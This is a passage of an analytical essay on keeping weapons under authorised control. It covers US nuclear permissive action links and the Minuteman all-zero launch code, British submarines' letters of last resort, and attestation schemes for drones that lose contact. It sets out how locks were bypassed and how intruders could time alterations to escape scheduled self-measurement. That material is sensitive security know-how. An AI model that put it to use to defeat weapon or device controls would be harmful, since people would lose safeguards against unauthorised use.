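1. to stop a single deranged person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat;
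4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim in part. The fourth could not be met until someone developed a weapon that would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered the weapons of American and allied forces in NATO, at a cost of about $23 million, with completion planned for August 1964.

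The military eventually accepted locks after being persuaded that they would give it more freedom to move its weapons. In a crisis, commanders want to scatter nuclear weapons so that an enemy cannot destroy or capture them together, but each new site is another place where control could fail. With locks, they could scatter the weapons and still control their use. The services also had a practical reason to agree. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for PALs were under way.

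Wiesner replied to those who feared that the code would not arrive in time that any level of command could hold it. If necessary, the American custodian at the site could have it, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks. He also pointed out that a code can travel wherever a launch order can, so the lock requires no additional link. Who holds the code therefore determines whether the weapon can be unlocked during an outage. If a distant headquarters holds it, the weapon stays locked whenever contact is lost before the code arrives. Giving the code to the custodian keeps the weapon usable through an outage of any length, but the lock then no longer restrains the custodian.

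### From three digits to twelve

The main types of lock differ in code length and in other ways. Published accounts disagree on some details, such as whether Category A codes had four digits or five.

| Lock | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | Later versions let two people know half the code each |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads |
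| Category B | 4 digits | Code entry from the cockpit; crews can relock the weapon and change the code; later models limit wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Limits wrong tries; possibly only a later Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several valid codes for one weapon; further codes for training and disablement |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with at least some electronic parts |

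In the early versions, crews plugged the coding equipment into the warhead, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Newer types replaced older ones slowly, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

Four digits give 10,000 possible codes, six give a million and twelve give a trillion. How much protection this offers depends on how many guesses the lock allows. For someone who guesses at random and never repeats a guess,

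chance of success = tries allowed × valid codes / possible codes.

With no limit on tries, a person entering one code every ten seconds could try every four-digit code in about 28 hours. If the lock allows ten tries, the chance of guessing the code falls to 1 in 1,000 for four digits and 1 in 100,000 for six. A Category D lock can accept any of six unlock codes, which raises the six-digit chance to about 1 in 17,000.

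A code is easier to guess under split knowledge, where two people each know half of it. An officer who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left, so ten tries give a one-in-ten chance of success. With a twelve-digit code, each officer would have a million possibilities left. Split knowledge is an offline form of approval by several people, because the two must agree but need no message from outside. If both belong to the same unit, it protects against one disloyal officer but not against the whole unit.

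When each weapon has several codes, a headquarters can unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission while the others stay locked. The approval therefore limits which weapons can be used, but once a weapon is unlocked, the PAL does not limit where or when the crew uses it.

### Why the lock moved inside the weapon

A longer code does not stop someone who bypasses the lock. Designers attached the first PALs to the weapon's electrical circuitry, then recognized that a person with tools could wire around them fairly easily. They moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so that anyone trying to reach it would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together.

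Some weapons can also disable themselves. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory started working on this in 1961 and had shown by 1964 that it could work. With Category D and F locks, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock leaves the weapon inoperative until the weapons plant reassembles it. The lock does not have to withstand every attack, because breaking in disables the bomb. This protection depends on the bomb being extremely hard to repair or replace.

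If a weapon disables itself when tampered with, an enemy who could trigger that response from outside could disarm it in wartime without capturing it. The protective barrier therefore has to react to a thief's tools but not to the effects of battle.

By the late 1980s specialists believed that even a thief with drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not cause a detonation without the code. Official descriptions are more cautious. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes PALs as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts, and a Department of Energy order uses the phrase "prevent or delay". This may be careful drafting for a stockpile that contained locks of several ages. Delay is still valuable because armed guards will be trying to recover the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires them to take "any and all actions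 necessary" to regain control immediately.

Sandia learned early that designers should not be the only people to test a lock. According to Stevens, a National Security Agency facility tried for about two weeks to pick the code of a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the lock's inventor, was not satisfied with that result. He found that the switch leaked information about its code as it operated, and devised a way to recover the code. From 1963, a separate group at Sandia worked with outside contractors to attack new designs, partly because nobody had specified the threats a lock should withstand. These tests covered only the hardware and not the management of the codes, where the best-known failure attributed to these locks occurred.

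### Unlocking before takeoff

Stevens explains that a weapon's safety switch and its use-control switch should close at different times. The safety switch prevents accidents, so it should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. The use-control switch should close as soon as possible after authorization arrives so that the weapon is ready, which means the PAL no longer restrains anyone during the time before the safety switch closes.

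When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, the PALs in their bombs were unlocked before takeoff. Some aircraft let the crew enter the code from the cockpit, but the B-1 lacked this feature, apparently to save money. In flight, a separate coded switch system blocked release of the weapons until the crew received an authorization code. The Defense Department's 1996 manual calls the version on strategic bombers the Code Enable System and lists it as a feature of the weapon system rather than the warhead. It controls what the crew can do in flight but probably offers less protection if someone removes an unlocked bomb from the aircraft.

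According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), crews also unlock the PALs on long-range missile warheads before fitting the warheads to missiles in silos or on submarines, so the PALs protect them only in storage and transit. Other codes and procedures control the launch.

The need for readiness could also weaken safety devices. Stevens describes a dispute over B61 bombs on F-4 fighters in Europe. The ageing F-4 could not send the bomb the special signal in flight that showed a human intended to use it. The loading crew could have given the signal on the ground, but the Air Force chose instead to bypass the safety device, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert without one of their two protections against accidental detonation.

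Some weapons had no PAL for years. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have them. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey clashed over Cyprus, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still lacked PALs and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of them. Installation took another two years and finished twelve years later than Kennedy's advisers had planned. During the Cyprus crisis, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told his British counterpart that the weapons in both countries were secure, according to records released by the National Security Archive. A year later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs mentioned that "a couple of Turks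 wandered into" areas that were presumably the storage sites.

### Eight zeros

The dispute over the all-zero code concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the United States first deployed in 1962. Bruce Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, according to the National Park Service, and later became a prominent critic of nuclear command procedures. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that he had recently asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on these missiles. McNamara had believed the locks were in place. According to Blair, they were, but McNamara was unaware that all the crews knew the code.

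Blair claims that until 1977, launch crews unlocked their missiles using a panel with all eight code wheels set to zero. The panel was in the underground launch centre, not inside the warhead, so his claim concerns a launch lock rather than a PAL in the strict sense. Blair's explanation, according to IFLScience, was that Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, worried less about unauthorized launches than about launching quickly.

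In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that an all-zero code had never been used to unlock or fire a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) disputed this using the Air Force's own documents. Under a technical manual in force in June 1973, crews had to keep the code wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a different code. The March 1978 manual included a step for entering one.

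Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, which meant relaxing the rule that two people always watch each other. To compensate, it removed the enable code from the launch centres and installed new panels that required a code sent with the launch order. According to the history, the purpose was to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability".

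This evidence strongly supports Blair. The Air Force's denial might be defensible if the zeros were only a resting position and not a code, but either way, a crew before 1977 had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, so the lock could not stop a crew that acted without orders. The length of the code made no difference, because even a random eight-digit number would have been just as weak if it were written on the panel.

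### Codes that remain valid after the order

Since 1977 the unlock code has arrived with the launch order. The lock can therefore hold back a crew that has not received the code, but a crew that has received it may keep it afterwards. Blair and colleagues examine what could happen after a limited nuclear strike. A president who wants only a few launches can send a selective code that unlocks particular missiles for particular targets. But the president also has reason to send codes for further strikes in advance, because some missiles might fail or the president might lose contact while moving to a safer place.

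The broadest approval is a universal unlock code, which lets crews launch all their missiles. If the president later decides against further strikes, the codes still work. Withdrawing them requires issuing new codes and physically carrying these, with related equipment, to each base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a missile base and can take days or weeks for submarines that have to return to port. During that time, a crew could launch without further authorization from the president. Blair and colleagues show that this is possible but don't estimate how likely a crew would be to do it. They conclude that no system can combine wartime flexibility with complete protection against unauthorized launch, and they recommend relying less on limited strikes.

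The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* explains that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. Permissive action links enforce that power against everyone below the president but do not restrain the president. A lock could require a second person's consent only if that person held part of the code and the president could not get it another way.

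### A lock for a cheap drone

A drone could use the same kind of check, and jamming during the flight would not affect the check. The crew would receive a code by radio, cable or courier and enter it before launch. But as on the B-1, once the lock is open it can no longer stop the mission. If the drone flies for 20 minutes without a link, the refusal delay can be as long as 20 minutes.

Public-key cryptography would improve on the old codes. The drone could store a public key and accept only a signed approval, so an enemy who took apart a captured drone would find nothing that could unlock the others. Sandia had built a prototype public-key PAL by 1998 but had not deployed it.

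The physical protection is much harder to copy on a small attack drone. Anyone can buy most of the drone's parts, including its control board, so someone who wants to remove the lock can replace the board that contains it. If the board destroys itself, they lose only that board. A few hours' delay achieves little, because nothing on the drone is as hard to replace as the working parts of a nuclear bomb, and no armed force will set out to recover each missing drone. Such a lock could meet the first two aims on Wiesner's list and part of the third, but it would fail the fourth, as the bombs did in 1962.

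The most valuable part of an autonomous drone may be its targeting software. A designer could encrypt the software so that it runs only after the drone receives a valid approval. Someone who replaced the control board would then have a drone that flies but cannot find targets by itself. This puts the lock inside a working part again. But the software has to be decrypted to run, and a person with physical access may be able to copy it then unless the chip protects it. One copy could run on thousands of drones. A determined unit might also install other targeting software.

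A lock that someone has to remove by hand from every drone would still hinder a unit or leader who wanted to misuse many of them. Changing one board is quick, but changing 10,000 takes many technicians, any of whom could refuse or report it. The enemy gains little from removing the lock, since it can build or buy its own drones.

Managing the codes would also be difficult. The United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in NATO Europe in the late 1960s and expected never to use most of them. By 2023 Ukraine was losing more drones than that every month. An army that launches hundreds of drones a day would be tempted to leave the codes with the launch crews, as Strategic Air Command did with the Minuteman until 1977.

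## Nuclear missile submarines: orders carried on board

An army that leaves the unlock codes with its launch crews gives up most of the lock's protection to keep its weapons usable. Navies deliberately accepted the same tradeoff for their missile submarines. On patrol, a submarine hides in the deep ocean for weeks or months. It listens for orders but almost never transmits, because transmitting could reveal its position. Headquarters therefore cannot tell whether a message has arrived, and a crew that receives no orders cannot ask why.

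### Why navies argued against code locks

Seawater blocks most radio signals. In the late 1980s the U.S. Naval Institute published two opposing articles on the problem. According to the critical one, very low frequency signals reach only about 30 feet down, so a submarine has to trail a long antenna near the surface to receive them. Extremely low frequency signals reach much deeper, but they carry information so slowly that a short instruction such as "raise antenna" takes about 15 minutes to send. The article also reports that McNamara said submarine missiles had no permissive action links because an unlocking code might not reach a submarine deep underwater.

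The other article, by retired Rear Admiral W. J. Holland, weakens this argument. Holland wrote that communication links to submarines were as good as those to land-based missiles, because the Navy broadcast continuously from many sites and kept transmitter aircraft in the air. If that was true, a code could have reached the submarine along with the launch order. McNamara's argument is strongest for the case where an attack has destroyed the transmitters, because a locked submarine might then never receive its code.

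Capture is also much less likely at sea than on a lightly guarded allied runway, because an enemy would first have to find the submarine.

The navies guarded against unauthorized launches by requiring the crew to take part, so a captain cannot launch alone. In 1985 Commodore Theodore Lewin, who headed the US Navy's strategic submarine division, told Congress that a launch without a presidential command was "procedurally" impossible and that crews underwent psychological screening. He also confirmed that the machinery did not require a presidential unlock.

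### The British arrangement

British submarines still have no lock that requires a code from ashore to launch their missiles. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later oversaw policy on nuclear communications at the Ministry of Defence, explains why in *United Kingdom*. Britain is small enough that one devastating strike could kill the prime minister and any deputies and destroy much of the communications network. If the missiles needed a code from ashore, that strike could also leave the submarine unable to launch. Gower infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch against a wide range of adversaries. The UK Defence Journal reports that a commander with the crew's support can launch without a code, and that only military discipline prevents this.

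While the government survives, an order to fire is a message from the prime minister that identifies the targets, sets the date and time of launch and can add other limits. Two operators handle it at every stage ashore. On board, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it with separate sets of cryptographic material. The crew can therefore tell a genuine order from a false one, but the missiles can be launched without that check succeeding.

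A sealed letter covers the case in which no order can come. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), published as Andy Burnham took office, describes the setting: military officials bring drafts, which the prime minister may use or ignore, and a shredder for the discarded versions. The historian Peter Hennessy lists four usual options, according to McKeon (2024), in *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM*:

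- retaliate;
- do not retaliate;
- place the submarine under an allied country's command, usually that of the United States or Australia;
- leave the decision to the captain.

The government has not published the list of options for the prime minister's letters to submarine captains. Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence for documents showing the options, and it replied that it held none and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters (*Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, 2026).

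The letter is kept on board in a small safe inside a larger one. The Independent reports that the inner safe also holds the key the captain turns to start a launch. Everyone who can open the safes is on the submarine.

### How a commander decides that the government is gone

Gower writes only that the commander must complete a complex process with many steps, which takes considerable time. Published accounts describe parts of it, though they come from different periods and may not all belong to one procedure:

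1. The commander looks for signs of an attack. Under the rules of 1983, for the older Polaris submarines, the trigger was either an evident nuclear attack on Britain or four hours without British naval communications, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Letters of last resort*, which cites a Cabinet Office brief.
2. The commander opened a first letter, from the head of the fleet, which set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Accounts of the present Trident submarines do not mention this letter.
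3. The crew monitors a range of other signals for evidence that the government still exists.
4. One of the last tests is whether *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, has been silent for several days, in Hennessy's account as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007).
5. The commander opens the safe and reads the prime minister's letter.

Most of these tests check whether something is absent, and an absence can have harmless causes. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. Such a short silence is hard to reconcile with a test that lasts several days. If the alert happened, the silence probably started the checks but came nowhere near completing them.

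Military links can also fail for reasons other than an attack. On 4 September 2026 a tethered balloon lifting a 1,500-metre antenna broke up over Yorkshire during a trial. In *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, Campbell (2026) calls it Britain's only emergency link for sending retaliation orders to the submarines, and reports that the Ministry of Defence would not say whether the cause was weather or sabotage. In 1990 the prime minister's private secretary had already described the system of the time as "inadequate and vulnerable", according to STV News' *John Major told UK's nuclear communications vulnerable*.

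Gower's account is much more favourable. Gower writes that the network has several independent paths and never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than 50 years. But those tests took place in peacetime, and Gower acknowledges that nobody can test the full system under the conditions that follow a nuclear attack. The submarine's crew could not then tell a surviving prime minister without a transmitter from a dead one. Listening for several days reduces the risk of this mistake because it gives a surviving government time to repair a link or find another. The submarine loses little by waiting, because it is hidden and can retaliate just as well a week later, but a drone with 20 minutes of battery cannot wait that long.

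### An approval that outlasts its author

The letter is an approval given in advance that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Unlike a credential, it depends on people to recognise the condition and understand the instruction. Its scope is secret, so outsiders cannot know whether a letter ordering retaliation names targets or leaves the choice to the commander.

The letter has no fixed expiry date either. It stays in force until the next prime minister's letter reaches the submarine, and nobody can exchange letters during a patrol (Naval Gazing, 2026). One submarine sailed shortly before Tony Blair became prime minister in 1997 and for nearly three months carried the instructions of his defeated predecessor, John Major. Hennessy recalls that Blair was "quite exercised" about this. If Blair disagreed with Major's instructions, the refusal delay on that submarine could have been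 almost three months.

The change of author matters because politicians have given opposite answers. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have used the weapons if necessary. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would not have retaliated if the decision had come to him, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008). Forces News claims that Major, Blair and Gordon Brown have disclosed that they ruled out strikes on civilian targets. Other accounts contradict this, saying that only the author ever knows what a letter contains.

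Because of this secrecy, no other approver can object to the order in advance. Officials destroy old letters unopened, so nobody can review them afterwards either. The secrecy has a strategic purpose, since an enemy that does not know what the order is must allow for retaliation. It also gives one person's judgment unusual weight. Gower notes that the British armed forces, unlike those of other nuclear states, formally advise only on what is technically possible, not on whether to launch.

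Even an ordinary firing order is hard to withdraw. Gower writes that a cancelling message may not arrive before launch unless the launch is set for much later than the order, and that nobody can redirect or destroy a missile in flight. Officials would therefore advise a prime minister with any doubts to hold back the order until the last safe moment. This is sound advice for any weapon that may not receive a cancellation. A prime minister cannot delay the letter in the same way, because it has to be on board before the crisis begins.

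*the bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, argues that the letters are far less important than people assume. They would matter only in the rarest of cases. Since 1994 the missiles have carried no targets in peacetime, and they are normally at several days' notice to fire, so a crew that read an order to retaliate would still have work to do before firing.

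### The American lock of the 1990s

The United States had used the same argument about lost messages but later changed its policy. The Pentagon's 1994 review of its nuclear forces called for coded controls on all American nuclear weapon systems by 1997, including those on submarines. In March 1995, Lord Kennet asked in the British parliament whether Britain's American-made Tridents would also have "coded control devices or permissive action links". The minister declined to give details, according to Hansard (1995).

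The new control was probably meant to close the gap Lewin had described to Congress, in which only procedure stopped a crew from launching. Its main effect is that the crew now lacks something it needs to launch until an order arrives from outside. Because codes already sent are slow to replace, the lock may no longer restrain a crew after the first order.

Accounts differ on what the lock is. The UK Defence Journal attributes control of American Tridents to permissive action links. Blair and colleagues attribute it to separate launch codes and say the links protect the warheads only in storage and transit. Their account is more specific and fits Lord Kennet's wording, which distinguishes coded control devices from permissive action links. A 2020 US Strategic Command instruction, quoted by Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, includes "Permissive Action Link (PAL) operations"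 among the steps between message and weapon release, but the passage covers nuclear weapons in general, so it does not settle which account is right. The Navy has published little about which part of the launch system the code unlocks.

With such a lock, an American submarine that never receives its code cannot fire, which is the outcome McNamara wanted to avoid. The United States can accept this risk more easily than Britain because its transmitters are spread over a much larger area and, Holland argued, its line of succession made it almost impossible to leave the country without a leader. The two navies use the same missile but resolve the always/never problem differently, probably because they expect different things to survive an attack.

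### The crew as the check

Nothing about the letter of last resort is automatic. The commander has to conclude that the government is gone, open the safe, read the letter and decide to act on it. Others have to bring the submarine to launch depth, prepare the missiles and fire them. Any of several people can stop the process by refusing. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* is therefore misleading when it likens the letter to an "automated fail-safe".

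A simple calculation shows why numbers help. Suppose that a launch needs five people and that each has a one-in-five chance of refusing a wrongful order. If they decide independently,

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − (4/5)⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

Real crew members are less independent than the calculation assumes, because they have the same training, serve under one captain and all know that radio contact has been lost. Gower writes that each patrol includes fairly frequent firing drills, some of which continue to a simulated launch. A sailor who has practiced the steps many times may repeat them without much thought. The protection against a mistaken launch could therefore be far lower than the calculation suggests, but nobody has measured it.

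A crew that can refuse a wrongful order can also refuse a lawful one. Because the crew has everything it needs to launch, it can retaliate even if the letter tells it not to. British planners accept both risks so that the submarine can still launch after the government has been destroyed.

### The same order given to a machine

An uncrewed weapon can also carry sealed instructions, much like a British submarine without its crew. The most obvious loss is that there is no crew to refuse an order. Software may have a rule that makes it reject certain orders, but someone had to write that rule beforehand, and a leader who controls the software can remove it. Adding more machines does not restore this protection, because computers that run the same program on the same data all give the same answer. Even with five such computers, the chance of a refusal in the example stays at one in five.

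An uncrewed weapon has nobody on board to read an order before it is carried out. A prime minister can keep the letter secret partly because an officer will eventually open and read it. If one person loads secret instructions onto a machine, other people may not learn what they say until it attacks. Other people therefore need to read the order before launch, in place of the crew.

Defenders of automation can reasonably reply that a machine follows written conditions more exactly than a crew does. It does not open the safe early out of fear or ignore an order to hold fire out of grief for a destroyed city. If the letter forbids retaliation, a machine that works correctly will not retaliate, whereas a British crew physically could. A machine can also apply a limit of four hours or ten kilometres without stretching it.

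This is an advantage when the machine can measure the condition and the author has chosen it well. The Radio 4 test meets neither requirement. Il Post reports that, until recently, Radio 4 was the only station submarines could receive, because it broadcast on long wave. A crew can learn why the programme has disappeared and disregard the test, but a machine exactly following the instruction "if *Today* is silent for several days, treat the government as destroyed" would treat the government as destroyed on every patrol after the long-wave signal ended.

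## Devices that measure themselves while no verifier is in reach

An uncrewed weapon that carries its orders on board will follow them only if it still runs the approved software. While it is out of contact, no remote verifier can check this. The device can attest without a live verifier in two ways. It can measure its own software on a schedule and store the results until someone collects them, or an onboard component can check the measurements and withhold a key the device needs to operate if the check fails.

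### Measuring on a schedule

In ordinary attestation, a device measures itself when a verifier requests it. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik proposed an alternative for small unattended devices in *ERASMUS* (2017) and expanded it in *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement* (2018). They argued that measuring on request misses malicious software that arrives and leaves between requests, and that it can interrupt the device during urgent work.

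ERASMUS protects a secret key, a clock and the measurement program from all other software on the device. In the version for the cheapest chips, the key and the program are in read-only memory. Hardware rules let only the measurement program read the key, and no software can set the clock. The process has five steps:

1. At a scheduled time, a timer starts the measurement program, and nothing can interrupt it until it finishes.
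2. The program computes a hash of the device's memory.
3. It uses the secret key to compute an authentication code over the time and the hash. Only someone with the key can compute or check this code.
4. The device stores the time, the hash and the code as one record in ordinary memory. When the store is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest.
5. When a verifier is next in contact, it collects the records, checks the codes and times, and compares the hashes with approved values.

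The records need no protection, because malicious software can delete or alter them but cannot forge a replacement without the key, and a missing record counts as evidence against the device. The clock must be protected. If malicious software could set the clock back, it could delete the record that exposed it, remove itself, and let the device make a clean record for the same time.

Since the device and the verifier share the key, the verifier could also forge records. This would matter if a government had to show an outside inspector that its weapons had run approved software, because anyone with the government's copy of the key could forge records showing approved software for any weapon. Carpent and colleagues note that digital signatures could replace the shared key, although each measurement would then take more computation. The inspector would need only the public key, and the signing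 key could stay inside the weapon, provided that nobody kept a copy at the factory.

A device can also tie its offline records to time without a clock. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a system for showing that a person wrote a text. The device receives a nonce before it loses contact, then runs a chain of deliberately slow hash computations starting from that nonce. Each step also takes in unpredictable input from the writer, so nobody can compute the chain in advance. A weapon might use noise from its camera or motion sensors instead, but the method would fail if an attacker could choose that input.

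The time ERASMUS takes to measure a device grows in proportion to the amount of memory measured. On an 8 MHz chip, measuring 10 kilobytes took 7 seconds. On a 1 GHz board, measuring 10 megabytes took less than 0.3 seconds, so a gigabyte of targeting software would take that board about half a minute. The design also needed extra hardware on the 8 MHz chip, with about 13 percent more registers and 14 percent more look-up tables (basic circuit elements) than the unmodified version.

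Collection is much faster because the device only reads and sends what it has stored. On the faster board, this took 0.015 milliseconds of computing. Sending the records takes longer, but a day's records at ten-minute intervals come to only about 10 kilobytes. A slow radio link of 100 kilobits per second could carry them in about a second, so a brief gap in the jamming would be enough.

### What a ten-minute schedule catches

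The measurement interval is the time between two measurements, and the collection interval is the time between two collections. Suppose that a device measures itself every 10 minutes and that a verifier collects the records every 24 hours. An intruder alters the software at a random time and restores it four minutes later. The records show this only if a measurement falls within those four minutes, so

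chance of escape = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

For two such intrusions at independent times, the chance that both escape detection is 36 percent, and the chance that all of five do is below 8 percent. An intrusion that lasts 10 minutes or longer always appears in the records. But the verifier receives no records until the next collection, so it may detect a lasting intrusion only a day later.

These odds hold only if the intruder does not know the schedule. If the gaps between measurements are fixed, an intruder who enters just after one measurement and leaves just before the next always escapes detection. ERASMUS can therefore vary the gaps, using a random-number generator seeded with the secret key to pick each one between two limits. Other software cannot read the timer.

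Suppose that each gap is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 18 minutes, which keeps the average at 10. The chances of escape are then:

| Length of intrusion | Fixed gaps, random entry | Fixed gaps, entry just after a measurement | Varied gaps, entry just after a measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| 9 minutes | 10% | 100% | 56% |
| 12 minutes | 0% | 0% | 38% |

With varied gaps, an intruder can no longer be certain of escaping, although a short intrusion still usually succeeds. However, some 12-minute intrusions that a fixed schedule would always catch now escape. Carpent and colleagues claim only "a bit of an extra edge" for irregular schedules. The lower limit on the gaps should be short, because an intruder who leaves within two minutes of a measurement runs no risk in this example.

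An enemy can lengthen the collection interval by jamming the link. If a device measures itself every ten minutes, a store with room for 144 records holds one day's history. After a three-day outage, the device would have overwritten the records from the first two days, so the store has to be large enough for the longest outage its designers expect.

Self-measurement can reveal an alteration but does not stop the device from acting. A drone on a 20-minute attack flight would make about two records and destroy them on impact. The method suits weapons that wait a long time before use better, such as a drone in a crate at a forward base or an uncrewed boat on a long patrol. Before launch, a commander could read the drone's records and see whether it had been altered for 10 minutes or more at any time since it left the depot. A check on the day of launch would show only the drone's present state.

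The unit that stores the drone can prevent measurements by removing the battery. The verifier then finds a gap in the records and has to decide whether a flat battery or tampering caused it.

### Measuring a device that is busy

A measurement that nothing can interrupt is dangerous on a moving vehicle if the same chip also steers it, because the chip cannot steer until the measurement ends. At 100 km/h, a drone would travel nearly 200 metres during a 7-second measurement.

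Carpent and colleagues describe a variant in which the device may abort a measurement and try again later in the same interval. Malicious software could then abort every measurement, so the verifier must limit how many consecutive missing records it accepts. If it accepts three and the intervals are ten minutes long, the software can stay on the device for almost 40 minutes. The researchers call this a matter for policy and do not offer a complete technical solution.

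Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, studied a method that lets other tasks run during a measurement. The device divides its memory into blocks and measures them in a secret random order, with interruptions allowed between blocks. Malicious software can move to a different block after each step, but it does not know which blocks the device has already measured. If it fits into one of n blocks, each step has a 1/n chance of catching it, so

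chance of escape = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37 percent when n is large.

The device can reduce this to less than 0.1 percent, but only by measuring its memory seven times. In tests on two common operating systems for small devices, small blocks left urgent tasks almost undisturbed, while large ones delayed them considerably. But with small blocks, the device has to keep a longer secret order in protected memory. The variants that Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon propose need less protected memory but more time and energy. Their analysis excludes physical attacks on the hardware, which a unit or an enemy holding the weapon could attempt.

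### Research on devices that lose contact

Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, in *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (2026), reviewed 110 papers from 2020 to 2025. Several of them deal with devices that lose power or contact, or that cannot stop work for a measurement:

- RESERVE is for devices that collect their own energy, for example from light. It checks as many parts of the software as the available energy allows and continues when power returns.
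- ITERATOR splits a measurement into independent rounds, so the device can do other work in between.
- PROVE publishes evidence to a log, where others can check it later without contacting the device.
- RealSWATT reserves one processor core for measurement, so the rest of the device can keep working.

In other designs, the devices check one another. Delica is designed for networks with unreliable connections and has selected devices combine the evidence. LICAPA looks for physical attacks, which usually take a device offline for some time. Each device must show recent timestamps endorsed by its neighbours, and a device that has been offline too long cannot do so. Wegscheider and colleagues report that this method distinguishes harmless disconnections from physical attacks more accurately than earlier ones.

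A group of drones might use such checks over short-range links while jamming cuts them off from headquarters. This could expose one drone that an enemy had captured and altered. It would give less protection against the military unit that operates the drones, which could alter all of them so that each reported the others as unaltered.

Most of the research relies on snapshots. Of the 110 papers, 72 use static evidence such as program files, and 85 measure at separate moments instead of continuously. Only 12 describe many devices checking many others. Three have drones in their titles, and the two on fleets and swarms use static snapshots. A long outage gives an attacker more time to alter the software after a snapshot.

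Most protocols for groups of devices are designed for small, cheap hardware with far less memory than a drone's targeting computer probably has. One person selected the papers, and the review was mainly about access to computer networks, so the counts better reflect the emphasis of civilian research than what armed forces may have built.

### A key sealed to approved software

Stored records cannot stop an altered weapon from attacking while it is out of contact. Preventing the attack requires a verifier on board the weapon. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this by letting one device hold several attestation roles at once, including that of an "inside Verifier".

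The simplest form of on-board judgment is a sealed key. It relies on a security chip, often a type called a Trusted Platform Module, which keeps keys and has registers that ordinary software can add to but not overwrite. Each program in the start-up chain sends the chip the hash of the next one, and the chip computes

new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement).

The register's final value depends on every measured program and the order in which they started. The chip releases a sealed key only if the register holds an approved value. Because the chip relies on other components to measure the software, the first program in the chain must be one that an attacker cannot change.

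On a drone, the process could work like this:

1. At the depot, technicians start the drone with approved software and record the register value.
2. They encrypt the drone's targeting software and seal the decryption key to that value.
3. Each time the drone starts, it measures its software again.
4. If the value matches, the chip releases the key and the drone can search for targets. If any measured program has changed, the chip keeps the key.

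This check does not need a link, a clock or a fresh message, so a sound drone keeps working under jamming and an enemy cannot disarm it by blocking the check. If the start-up software has been altered, the drone cannot use its targeting software, even with a perfect link. A unit cannot widen the list of permitted targets by editing a measured program. It also cannot copy the encrypted software to another control board and run it without the key, although it could still install different targeting software there.

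If the approvers find a fault in an approved version while the drone is out of contact, the chip will keep releasing the key to that version until a message or a technician reaches the drone.

A separate arming switch would make it harder for altered software to get around the check. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (Moustafa, Niemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol that lets a small sensor or actuator check the computer that controls it. The actuator sends an encrypted random number through the controller to a verifier and accepts commands only after a positive result comes back with the same number. The controller cannot read or forge this result. The actuator's part of the protocol fits in 6 kilobytes of code.

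The actuator communicates only with the controller, but the controller still has to reach the verifier. On a weapon, this exchange would have to happen before launch, or the verifier would have to be on board. Proving that such small checking programs are correct now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

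### What measuring at start-up misses

A start-up measurement describes the software as the device loaded it. An attacker may later exploit a flaw in a running program, for example through a malformed radio message, and change the program in memory. The register still holds its approved value, and the chip has already released the key.

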